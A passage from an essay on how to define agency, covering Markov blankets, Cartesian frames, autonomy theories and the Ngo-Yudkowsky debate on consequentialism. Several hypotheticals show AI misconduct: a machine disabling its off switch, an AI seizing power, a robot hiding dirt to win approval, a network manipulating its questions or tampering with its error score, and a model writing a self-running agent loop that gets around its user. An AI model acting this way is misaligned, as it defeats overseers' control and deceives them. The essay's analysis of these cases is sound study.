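Every set of variables in such a graph has a blanket, so having one can't be what makes the thermostat a separate thing. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports that critics have raised this objection, and have also objected that flames and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings and have moving boundaries. The paper replies that earlier work looked only for fixed blankets, and it proposes blankets that can move. This is a good answer to the objection about flames, but it doesn't help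 to choose among the three rows in the table.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses blankets more ambitiously in his *free energy principle*, to argue that the inside of a lasting system can be said to hold beliefs about the outside. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that three of the six steps in one version of the argument don't hold. The critique doesn't cover later versions, which make a different claim. Seth and colleagues also discuss a complaint by Bruineberg and colleagues that researchers fail to distinguish between blankets as a statistical tool for analysing a model and blankets that are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. Finding a blanket in a model doesn't establish that there is a matching boundary in the world.

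Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, defends the principle against the charge that some interesting systems have no blanket by citing work on "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The chance of finding a soft blanket approaches certainty as the number of variables grows. This makes the mathematics widely applicable, but if nearly every large system has a blanket, including a rock, then having one is not enough to make something an agent.

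### Drawing the line in different places

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers a way to compare many possible boundaries between an agent and its environment, without looking for a single correct one. It defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the outcome of each combination. A small frame can be written as a table. In the paper's example, a driver chooses a road, the environment determines the weather, and the numbers in the table show how much the driver likes each result.

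| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two rows with the same entries count as one option, because choosing between them makes no difference. A rock that can only stay put has one row. If the driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, the table gains a row. If the driver then promises never to use that road, the table loses the row. The driver who has made the promise is a *subagent* of the driver who hasn't, with the same environment and fewer options. Bratman's intentions can be described well in the same way, as commitments that remove options.

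The framework makes precise what follows from a boundary once someone has drawn it, but it doesn't determine which frame is right. Swapping the rows and columns gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent, choosing among rain, cloud and sun, and the driver is part of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the agent can choose freely among its options. They also leave probabilities over the environment for later work, so a frame can't yet express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

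### Testing a candidate

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a given physical system can be read as solving a decision problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone can't see the true state of the world directly, receives signals about it, and earns rewards that depend on that state and on their actions. The candidate is a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs. It passes if we can assign each internal state a set of probabilities about the hidden world, such that two things hold:

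- *The beliefs update correctly.* Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's probabilities are the ones that Bayes' rule gives.
- *The actions are optimal.* In every state, the output is the best action for someone with those beliefs and that goal.

An agent, on this definition, is the machine together with the problem.

Suppose a mechanical mouse has two internal states. Each day it hears a noise from the left or the right, switches to the matching state and goes that way. The noise comes from the cheese's side 80% of the time. If someone puts the cheese on a random side each day, we can interpret one state as the belief that the cheese is 80% likely to be on the left, and the other as the belief that it is 80% likely to be on the right. Going toward the noise is then the best action. If the cheese never moves, this interpretation fails. After two noises from the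 left, the probability that the cheese is there should be 0.64/0.68, or 94%, but the mouse is in the same state as it was after one.

The mouse passes the test as long as some problem fits, whether or not that problem matches its real surroundings. If the real cheese never moves, a mouse that we interpret as expecting daily changes has a wrong model but draws the right conclusions from it. Biehl and Virgo want the test to allow this, since an agent can be mistaken. But it makes the test easy to pass, since any machine solves a trivial problem in which the hidden world has only one state and every action earns zero. Yet the test excludes anything that reasons only approximately.

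Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their test starts from a machine that somebody has already separated from the rest of the universe. The test could therefore help decide whether that machine contains a particular agent, but not which part of the universe to test. It also ignores how the machine came about, whereas Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat's creation process as part of the agent.

### Systems that make their own boundary

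Biologists and philosophers of biology make the bolder proposal that some systems mark themselves off from their surroundings. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* (2009) that otherwise we face a regress, because an observer who draws an agent's boundary would need another observer to draw theirs, and so on. A cell marks itself off by building and repairing its own membrane, whereas a clock's parts belong together only because people use them to tell the time.

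"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. *Individuality* means that the system defines itself as a unit. *Interactional asymmetry* means that it is the source of its activity. *Normativity* means that it acts by its own norms and can succeed or fail by them.

The second condition is the hardest to state. Requiring an agent to supply the energy for its actions would exclude a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it. Looking for statistical signs that the agent drives the interaction isn't enough either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off follow almost the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require the system to change the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

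$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike, but in the third, the system's own state determines a change in one of the conditions, $p$, for some period $T$. By jumping, the diver switches from standing on rock to falling through air, and after that gravity causes nearly all of the motion. They concede that whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice.

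Their own examples show how the conditions come apart.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell during passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

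Each verdict applies to an interaction, and the person with tremors is still an agent in other respects. The full definition combines the conditions by defining an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on another in the network, enables another, and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interactions with its environment in ways that help sustain the network. All living things meet this definition, but an agent need not be alive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, applies the approach to everything from protocells to people.

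*Defining Agency* doesn't mention thermostats, but it excludes systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside. A thermostat arguably meets the condition of asymmetry, since its switch changes how the heater and the room interact. It fails the other two conditions because a factory made it, its owner chose the target of 20 degrees, and nothing happens to it if the room stays at 12. The chess program fails for the same reasons, however well it plays. A guided missile also fails, since reaching its target destroys it. Excluding these systems is a problem for anyone who wants a theory of planners, but the conditions explain why many people feel that a bacterium has something at stake and a thermostat doesn't.

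Some thermostats may still fit the wording. Suppose a thermostat runs on a battery that stops working below 5 degrees. The battery powers the switch, the switch runs the heater, and the heater keeps the battery warm enough to work. Each process depends on another and would stop without it, and the system keeps itself running by turning on the heater.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, tighten the account in a way that excludes this device. They group the 2009 definition with others that they find too permissive, because flames and hurricanes also persist. In their theory, an autonomous system must produce and maintain the structures that make its processes possible, and nothing in the battery's loop makes a new battery or switch. They then separate four conditions that others often run together:

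- *Autonomy* is regenerating the structures that the system depends on, while matter and energy flow through it.
- *Goal-directedness* is a bias toward states in which the system survives.
- *Agency* is adjusting in advance to possible futures, using an internal organisation that the system itself maintains.
- *Open-endedness* is being able to change what the system senses, does and counts as relevant.

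López-Díaz and Gershenson explicitly exclude an ordinary thermostat from agency because someone else specified its sensor, its switch and its standard of success. They also exclude a trained language model on its own, because it doesn't maintain its hardware or energy supply, but they allow that it could be one component of a larger system that qualifies.

They also suggest measurements. One, the Semantic Closure Index, is the weighted share of a system's sensing and controlling parts that the system makes or maintains itself:

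$$\mathrm{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i \, m_i \, f_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

The weight $W_i$ is how much part $i$ matters to survival. The variable $m_i$ is 1 if the system maintains that part, and $f_i$ is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts sensing or control; both are 0 otherwise. A thermostat scores 0, however accurate it is, because it maintains none of its parts. A cell that maintained parts carrying 90% of the total weight would score 0.9. The direct test of maintenance is to damage a part and see whether the rest of the system restores it. López-Díaz and Gershenson present these measures as first approximations and warn against combining them into a single score for agency.

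This approach comes closer than the others to finding a boundary that nobody has specified in advance. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an ideal definition would take an unlabelled physical system and separate the agent from its environment almost automatically, which is what the sealed box requires, but they admit that theirs can't do this yet. López-Díaz and Gershenson still ask the investigator to choose a scale, a period of time and a candidate boundary, and then to check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. They regard Markov blankets as useful only for describing a boundary that the organism has already built.

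### Relative to what?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any answer depends on a choice. They split the biological account into four properties and argue that each depends on a prior commitment. Together, the four commitments make up a *reference frame*.

- *Individuality* depends on where we draw the line. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to what the person is exploring. In a learning system built on a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or just its last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy can change with that choice.
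- *Being the source of action* depends on which causal variables we include. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall, while a bird is the source of its flapping. But Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
- *Having a goal* depends on a principle for excluding empty goals. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
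- *Adapting* depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues offer these as philosophical arguments and leave an exact definition of reference frames, and a proof, to future work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems stronger than what they show. Speed also depends on the frame, but a seated train passenger's speed is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to the seat, and neither figure is arbitrary. Physicists also have rules for converting measurements between frames, and they know which quantities stay the same in all of them. Nobody has such rules for agency, so the comparison only partly supports calling agency relational.

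The four arguments also differ in strength. The first partly changes the subject. The person and the person with the stick are two systems, so it isn't surprising if they have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and rest their case on all four arguments. The argument about goals is better, but different principles for excluding empty goals often lead to the same conclusion once there is enough evidence. In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld, one short run to a balloon persuaded even a sceptical observer. Reasonable frames will probably differ for a long time on whether a thermostat is an agent, but hardly at all on whether a dog is.

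A defender of the biological account could add that some of these commitments are just choices of definition. Whether a whale is a fish depends on what we mean by "fish", but once we have settled that, no further choice remains. Likewise, if we define an agent as something that builds and repairs its own boundary, the edge of a cell doesn't depend on who is looking. This reply works less well for a beaver than for a cell, because whether the dam a beaver repairs is part of the beaver depends on how broadly we read "repairs its own boundary".

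### Redrawing the thermostat

Moving the boundary of a thermostat shows how much is up to the observer. If we draw the boundary around the device, the input is the room's temperature and the output is a signal to the heater. Nearly all the verdicts so far are based on this boundary.

If the system includes both the heater and the room, its input is the weather and its output is the heat that escapes through the walls. Suppose the room stays at 20 degrees and loses 100 watts for every degree of difference from the temperature outside. It then gives off 1,000 watts when the street is at 10 degrees and 2,000 when the street is at zero. Someone who sees only this input and output might say that the system's goal is to warm the street, and that it works harder on colder days. That goal fits what they see as well as the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

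Insulating the walls would test whether the system's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees or to warm the street. If the insulation halves the heat lost per degree, the system gives off 1,000 watts on a freezing day instead of 2,000. It does nothing to make up the difference, and the room stays at 20 degrees. The observer chose the boundary, but couldn't then freely choose which goal to attribute to the system inside it. In this sense, agency seems relational without being arbitrary.

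If we count the thermostat's designer or owner as part of the system, the system passes nearly every test, because it can plan, adapt to a reversed heater, and repair the thermostat. But a person together with a rock would pass too, even though the rock contributes nothing. One remedy is to look for the smallest part that still passes, which would exclude the rock and probably the thermostat. This works when a system divides cleanly, a property Flint calls duality. It gives no clear answer for a tree, or for a slime mould, in which the same material senses the surroundings and moves the body.

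### Agents made of agents

A definition of agency should probably allow one agent to contain others. We can often predict what a firm will do by treating it as an agent, but counting only the smallest part that qualifies would also exclude the firm, because each of its employees is already an agent.

A Cartesian frame can be written as a table in which the rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's possible states, and each cell is an outcome. Suppose a firm chooses a high or low price and whether to advertise, while demand is either strong or weak. The firm's table has four rows and two columns, giving eight outcomes. The pricing department controls only the price, so advertising becomes part of its environment, and its table has the same eight outcomes in two rows and four columns. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent, such as the pricing department,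 can be derived from the larger agent in at most two steps. The larger agent gives up some of its options, and then hands part of the remaining choice to the environment.

A contractor who runs the firm's advertising can likewise be counted as part of the firm or part of its environment. The frames show what each answer implies but don't determine whether the contractor belongs to the firm. They also give the group its own options, which its members may not have individually, so we can ask whether the group chooses well separately from whether its members do. For example, directors with consistent preferences can form a board with circular ones, and philosophers have argued that irrational members can sometimes form a rational group.

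López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that institutions have memory, coordinated control and plans, but don't think these are enough to make an institution an agent. They require evidence that the institution as a whole regenerates what it depends on, has its own conditions for survival, and senses and controls things in ways that its members' agency doesn't fully explain. A firm that loses its head of finance and fills the post through its own procedures meets part of this requirement. A department that would close unless head office rescued it is a weaker candidate. Producing other things isn't enough, since a factory can build robots without maintaining itself.

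Agents inside an agent can also work against it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a system that delegates a subgoal, such as making money, to a part that pursues only that subgoal. Suppose a firm's product costs $40 to make. At $50 it sells 100 units, for $5,000 in revenue and $1,000 in profit. At $42 it sells 150 units, for $6,300 in revenue and $300 in profit. If the firm pays its sales department by revenue and lets it set the price, the department will choose $42. An observer who draws one boundary around the whole firm and assumes it maximizes profit will wrongly predict $50.

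## The role of consequentialism

AI researchers often use *consequentialism* to mean choosing actions by their predicted outcomes. A sales department does this when it charges $42 because it expects that price to bring in the most revenue. The researchers took the word from moral philosophy, where it means the theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Someone can choose by predicted outcomes without holding that theory, as a burglar might when comparing three ways into a house and picking the quietest. Someone who defends the theory may also act mostly out of habit.

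Most definitions of agency mention goals, targets or effects, which suggests that every agent may choose actions for their outcomes. People who keep a promise to their own disadvantage look like a counterexample, unless keeping the promise is the outcome they want.

### Why a goal is shorter than a rulebook

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the question in September 2021, in a long written conversation about how hard it is to make AI safe. Yudkowsky described consequentialism as a search for an action $a$ that makes

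$$S(R(a))$$

high, where $R$ gives the result of the action and $S$ scores the result. For the sales department, $R$ gives the number of sales at each price and $S$ converts that number into revenue.

People don't have this formula in their heads, but a person who finds food in one environment also finds it in a very different one, so something inside them must in effect be finding movements that lead to food. Yudkowsky argued that human minds contain only fragments of consequentialism, and achieve things only to the extent that those fragments add up to something like the ideal. In the same way, an engine has to obey the laws of thermodynamics even if it looks nothing like the idealised engine in a physics textbook.

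Ngo suggested that following rules might be just as natural for a mind as pursuing goals. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. An official who understands the goal can work out what to do in each new situation, but someone who writes rules for the official has to foresee every situation, as does someone who writes a lookup table for the robot vacuum.

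Ngo agreed and said the original claim had been far too general. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the conversation, added that rules also make the people who follow them easier to reason about and therefore easier to trust, and that others accept some loss of competence in return. This explains why offices still have rulebooks, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that rulebooks are a less effective way to get results.

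Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it produces. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time to some outcome, so anything that reliably produces good plans is selecting outcomes, whatever its method. A system whose plans led to no particular outcome would do no better than one that moved at random. His example without a mind was a broken time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to more paperclips. If disabling its off switch would lead to more paperclips, the machine will output the actions that disable it, although nothing inside the machine wants or predicts anything.

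Consequentialism now describes the relation between a system's outputs and their results, much as optimisation power does, rather than how the system thinks. An observer can therefore apply the idea without inspecting the system's internals, but the choice of scoring function $S$ becomes crucial. Shah's example of the twitching robot shows that every system selects outcomes that score high on some function, so Yudkowsky's claim has content only if $S$ scores something beyond the behaviour itself.

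Ngo also described a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Given a situation and a goal, it writes down a plan, as a chess program does when it analyses a game from a hundred years ago. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that describing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed and thought such a system would be somewhat safer, but noted that anyone could turn it into an ordinary consequentialist by giving it the real situation and connecting its output to something that acts. The planner meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. It meets Kumar and Kokotajlo's definition of planning only when combined with whoever follows its instructions, because that definition includes acting on the plan.

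Ngo and Yudkowsky never settled how closely effectiveness and consequentialism go together in practice. Ngo expected that AI systems could become better than people at science while remaining much less agent-like, if their training rewarded understanding rather than action. Yudkowsky granted that a system might prove a hard theorem using a vast store of memorised patterns and a lot of search, without any aims in the wider world. But he expected training to find general methods first, because they solve many subproblems. For example, a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Their main evidence was GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

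### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo had already proposed a list of abilities that make a system goal-directed, with consequentialism as only one of them:

1. *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
3. *Consequentialism*: it decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes.
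4. *Scale*: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
5. *Coherence*: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
6. *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo thinks that a calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. The chess program plans and judges its plans by their outcomes, but it has no self-awareness and its goals are limited to the game. The sphex wasp lacks flexibility.

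If planning and consequentialism are separate abilities, a system should be able to plan without choosing by outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot compares two routes. Crossing a garden takes 10 minutes and breaks two rules, while the pavement takes 25 minutes and breaks none. A robot that scores routes by arrival time crosses the garden. A robot that scores them by rules broken chooses the pavement, and would do so even if that route took two hours.

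The second robot is still partly consequentialist, because it compared only routes that reach the customer. If it cared only about rules, it could stay in the depot without breaking any. A priest arranging a day of six religious rites is a clearer example. There are 720 possible orders, and the priest may think hard about them and pick the one that best fits the tradition, even if it will make everyone leave by noon. The priest plans in Ngo's sense without being a consequentialist. The priest also meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because fidelity to a tradition is a score, but not Kumar and Kokotajlo's, which requires good predicted consequences.

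Yudkowsky could reply that a day of correctly ordered rites is itself an outcome. Whether that reply works depends on what counts as an outcome.

### Future states and present conduct

In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes *preferences about future states* from other preferences. Someone with preferences about future states chooses between actions by what the world will be like after the action is over, preferably long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. For example, suppose a restaurant customer pays a cent for each round of pizza swaps that ends with the pizza they started with. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they get, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

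Byrnes used the distinction to sketch an AI that makes paperclips but leaves people in charge. It would score each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combine the scores. Suppose one plan is to seize power, make paperclips for a century and then hand power back. It scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for control, while a modest plan scores 0.6 and 0.9. The averages are 0.5 and 0.75, so the AI picks the modest plan. An AI that scored only the final state would give the first plan a 1 on both, since people do end up in control.

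Byrnes concludes that an AI, like a person, could have both consequentialist and non-consequentialist preferences. He accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will end up with more of them than an AI with both kinds of preferences.

One reader pointed out that earlier papers on the same problem had already let utility depend on whole histories. Another objected that Yudkowsky never meant preferences about a final state but preferences about entire worlds, such as wanting diamonds while the stars last and paperclips afterwards. Byrnes answered that these are still preferences about future states, because what happens while the agent is acting has no special role in them. This second reader also suspected that only the parts of an agent that care about how the world unfolds get anything useful done, and that those parts would exploit the others, and asked for a mathematical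 version of the proposal. Byrnes couldn't supply one, but replied that people already act on ideas that combine actions with their results, such as going to a football game.

The request for mathematics seems fair for a safety proposal, but the distinction is useful without it. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a long course of action has no obvious end, but it still raises a problem for the claim that all agents care about outcomes. If outcomes include the agent's own conduct, the claim is as empty as it was for the twitching robot. Otherwise, it is false of the priest and of people who keep promises to their own disadvantage.

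### Rules, approval and blind spots

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important motivations for safety are those that make an AI reject certain actions. On this view, a safe AI would be more like a virtuous person, or a follower of *deontology* (the ethics of duties and rules), than like someone who shares our long-term aims. Would such a system count as an agent?

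An agent can predict outcomes without ranking actions by their total results. A financial adviser who never deceives clients is plainly an agent. Following this rule requires a world model, because the adviser has to predict what each client will believe after hearing a sentence. The adviser's policy also responds to the effects of words, since the adviser would be free to use a misleading phrase if it stopped misleading people. But the adviser won't deceive one client to stop colleagues from deceiving five, whereas someone who wanted to minimize deception in the world would. A clerk who stamps every blue form, whatever the stamp now means, follows a rule in a much weaker sense and, while doing so, is closer to what Orseau and colleagues call a device.

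A system that acts for approval could work in two ways. Suppose a cleaning robot can remove the dirt, after which its owner will approve 90% of the time, or push it under the rug, after which the owner will approve 95% of the time because the room looks clean sooner. A robot that tries to bring about approval pushes the dirt under the rug. This is still consequentialism, as Yudkowsky said of plans chosen to make people press "approve", with the button press as the outcome. Another robot might predict whether the owner would approve of the action if shown exactly what it involved. This robot would reject using the rug, and it has no reason to influence whether the owner actually presses anything. It isn't steering toward approval, although it relies on the owner's judgement, and the owner presumably dislikes dirty rugs because of their consequences. Most definitions would count the second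 robot as an agent too, because it uses a model of what the owner wants and adjusts when that changes.

Other systems pursue outcomes but ignore some of the ways they could influence them. Demski calls this *Partial Agency* (2019). For example, in a game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if both go straight, each loses 10. In the *mixed equilibrium*, each goes straight 10% of the time. Either move is then worth −0.1 on average, so neither driver can gain by changing. But this reasoning treats the other driver's habits as fixed. If opponents learn that a driver goes straight half the time, they do best to swerve every time, and that driver averages 0.5.

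Let $f(a, b)$ be the average score of a driver who plays $a$ against opponents who expect $b$. In equilibrium, a strategy $x$ satisfies

$$x \in \arg\max_a f(a, x)$$

The driver optimises the first argument and ignores the second, though the driver's habits determine both. A driver with what Demski calls full agency would maximise $f(x, x)$.

Ordinary training often produces the same blind spot. Suppose a network answers one question today and another tomorrow, and training penalises its errors. Honest answers would receive a penalty of 1.0 each day. A manipulative answer today would receive 1.2 but change the world so that tomorrow's question is easy and the penalty is only 0.3. Manipulation gives the lower total, 1.5 instead of 2.0, but training that scores each answer separately favours the honest answer today because its penalty is lower. Tomorrow's low penalty reinforces whatever gave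 the easy answer, not the part of the network that made the question easy. Demski notes that we want this from a forecaster, who should match the forecast to the weather without changing the weather to fit it.

The existence of partial agents is puzzling because a full agent would seem able to do better in any contest. Demski tentatively answers that learning requires doing roughly the same thing repeatedly with feedback, which divides time into episodes, and that effects across episodes mostly go unrewarded. Full agency may be an ideal that nothing reaches. One reader objected that a capable enough network could develop a goal concerning the stored error value itself and tamper with it, and that scoring one question at a time would not prevent this. Another thought this unlikely because networks tend to acquire simpler goals.

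Demski admits that the concept is probably confused, since someone who cares only about today may just have an unusual preference about time. That seems right, and it means that a short-sighted system is still consequentialist. A mouse that wants only today's cheese still chooses actions by their results, but it considers fewer results. The forecaster is a better exception to consequentialism, because it aims for accuracy but ignores the most direct way to achieve it.

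### In the system or in what made it

The drivers and the forecaster raise the question of where to look for consequentialism, which Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed using the example of a cat. The cat's visual cortex recognises a mouse, and its motor system produces a pounce. Someone might examine every neuron and find no part that compares plans, yet the whole cat catches mice in many different rooms. In Yudkowsky's account, each failed pounce adjusts parts of the brain, so that just looking up stored patterns later produces a better pounce. The visual cortex is part of this process only to the extent that missing a mouse changes it.

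Ngo proposed evolution, reinforcement learning and planning as three levels of consequentialism. Yudkowsky agreed on the facts but preferred to say that evolution built two kinds of local rule into animals, one that learns from success and failure and another that searches through imagined plans. Only planning uses predicted outcomes, since evolution and reinforcement learning use past ones. Yudkowsky called evolution only pseudo-consequentialist.

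| System | What fits its behaviour to its results |
|---|---|
| ball in a valley | nothing |
| thermostat | its designer's predictions |
| tree | its ancestors' results |
| network with frozen weights | results during training, and perhaps its own predictions |
| cat | its ancestors' results and its own |
| chess program | its own predictions, within the game |
| firm | its own results and predictions |

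Like Hubinger and colleagues, Ngo separates a system's purpose from its own goals. Insects maintain complicated societies through instincts that evolution gave them, without needing to understand those societies. The difference matters when conditions change, because an ant may have no way to adjust. If pouncing stops working on a newly polished floor, a cat improves over many attempts, while a planner that knows about the polish can adjust before its first attempt.

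### A program that writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, argues that focusing too much on whether a system is an agent misses the danger. Veedrac imagines a text-predicting model that seems as safe as possible. It has no wants, no memory between runs and no plans longer than about ten seconds of human thought. When a user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

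The user in the story reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or placed a pile of orders. Or one of the model's replies might have identified poor coordination among the many copies and begun to fix it, until a cluster of computers was pursuing paperclips very efficiently. The model never wanted any of this. Its training made it good at finding answers that work, and an agent was one such answer. If its user forbade it to call itself, it might suggest calling a different model.

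Veedrac contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view that searching through possible futures is the core of the danger. In the story, searching happens only during training, where it hurts nobody, and later, inside the program. Veedrac concedes that the model's answer involved some consequentialism, because the model had some idea of what the program would do.

A critical reader of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* replied that agency and optimisation power are not independent under any reasonable definition, and that the essay presents an intuition as an argument. The first complaint seems largely right. On most definitions, a system that is very good at reaching targets in varied surroundings is at least a strong candidate for agency. The essay's story is also invented, and its disaster requires a person to run the program, which is a real safeguard that a scheming agent would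 try to get around. But the story does show, more narrowly, that a system can meet a definition of agency when one of its parts does not, and that the difference can be a few lines of code. The program in Veedrac's story, a model in a loop with tools, is also close to what companies now sell as an agent.

### What each definition demands

The definitions differ in how much consequentialism they build in, and some require none.

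| Whose definition | What an agent is | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Poole and Mackworth | something that acts in an environment | nothing |
| Dennett; Orseau and colleagues | a system that goals predict well | behaviour as if outcomes mattered |
| von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, used as a definition | a maximiser of expected utility | the same, or nothing if utility can depend on actions |
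| Flint | a process that reaches a target | a reliable outcome, without any choosing |
| Hubinger and colleagues | a system that searches | explicit scoring of options, usually by predicted outcomes |
| Kumar and Kokotajlo | a planner | explicit prediction, or behaviour that matches it |
| Kenton and colleagues | a system that would adapt to different effects | a policy that depends on outcomes |
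| Barandiaran and colleagues | a system that regulates itself and its surroundings | actions that help keep it going, without prediction |

Flint and Hubinger et al. defined optimisation rather than agency, so their rows show what agency would require if it were the same as optimisation.

Kenton and colleagues' requirement is the closest to consequentialism without prediction. If a graph includes a variable for whether the rites followed the tradition, the priest's choice of order responds to that variable, and the method identifies him as an agent with that goal. It doesn't identify him as an agent if the graph includes only attendance, donations and other later effects, because changing those doesn't change his choice. The dilemma about outcomes therefore recurs as a choice about which variables to include in the graph.

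### Part of agency, or one kind of it?

The best case for making consequentialism part of agency is that it is hard to say what would be left of agency without it. If nothing in a system or its history fitted its behaviour to its effects, any success it had would be luck, like that of a rock that happens to block a pipe. The clearest agents among the test cases respond to results, and so does the adviser who follows a rule against deception. Yudkowsky also argues, in his point about rulebooks, that behaviour that ignores results soon fails in a complicated world.

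But the argument from rulebooks is about effectiveness, and an agent can be ineffective. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon was still an agent, and so is a person who sticks to a bad rule. Requiring explicit prediction would also exclude bacteria, which many biologists consider agents, as well as much of what people do out of habit, in imitation of others or to keep a promise. A person keeping a promise is a much clearer case of agency than a thermostat, so a definition that ranks the thermostat higher is wrong.

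Choosing by predicted outcomes seems to be one kind of agency, though probably the most powerful kind. Agency itself seems to require a weaker condition, that a system's behaviour depends in some way on its effects. The things the agent cares about can include its own conduct. Someone who thinks agency must be a property of the system, not of its history, will also require this dependence to continue while the system runs, which would count a cat as an agent but not a thermostat.

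Knowing whether an agent has preferences about future states helps predict what it will do. Byrnes notes that the argument for convergent instrumental goals depends on such preferences. The argument applies to a firm that wants to be large in ten years, and much less to an adviser who wants only to be honest at this afternoon's appointment. Both are agents, but only the firm has an obvious reason to gather resources.
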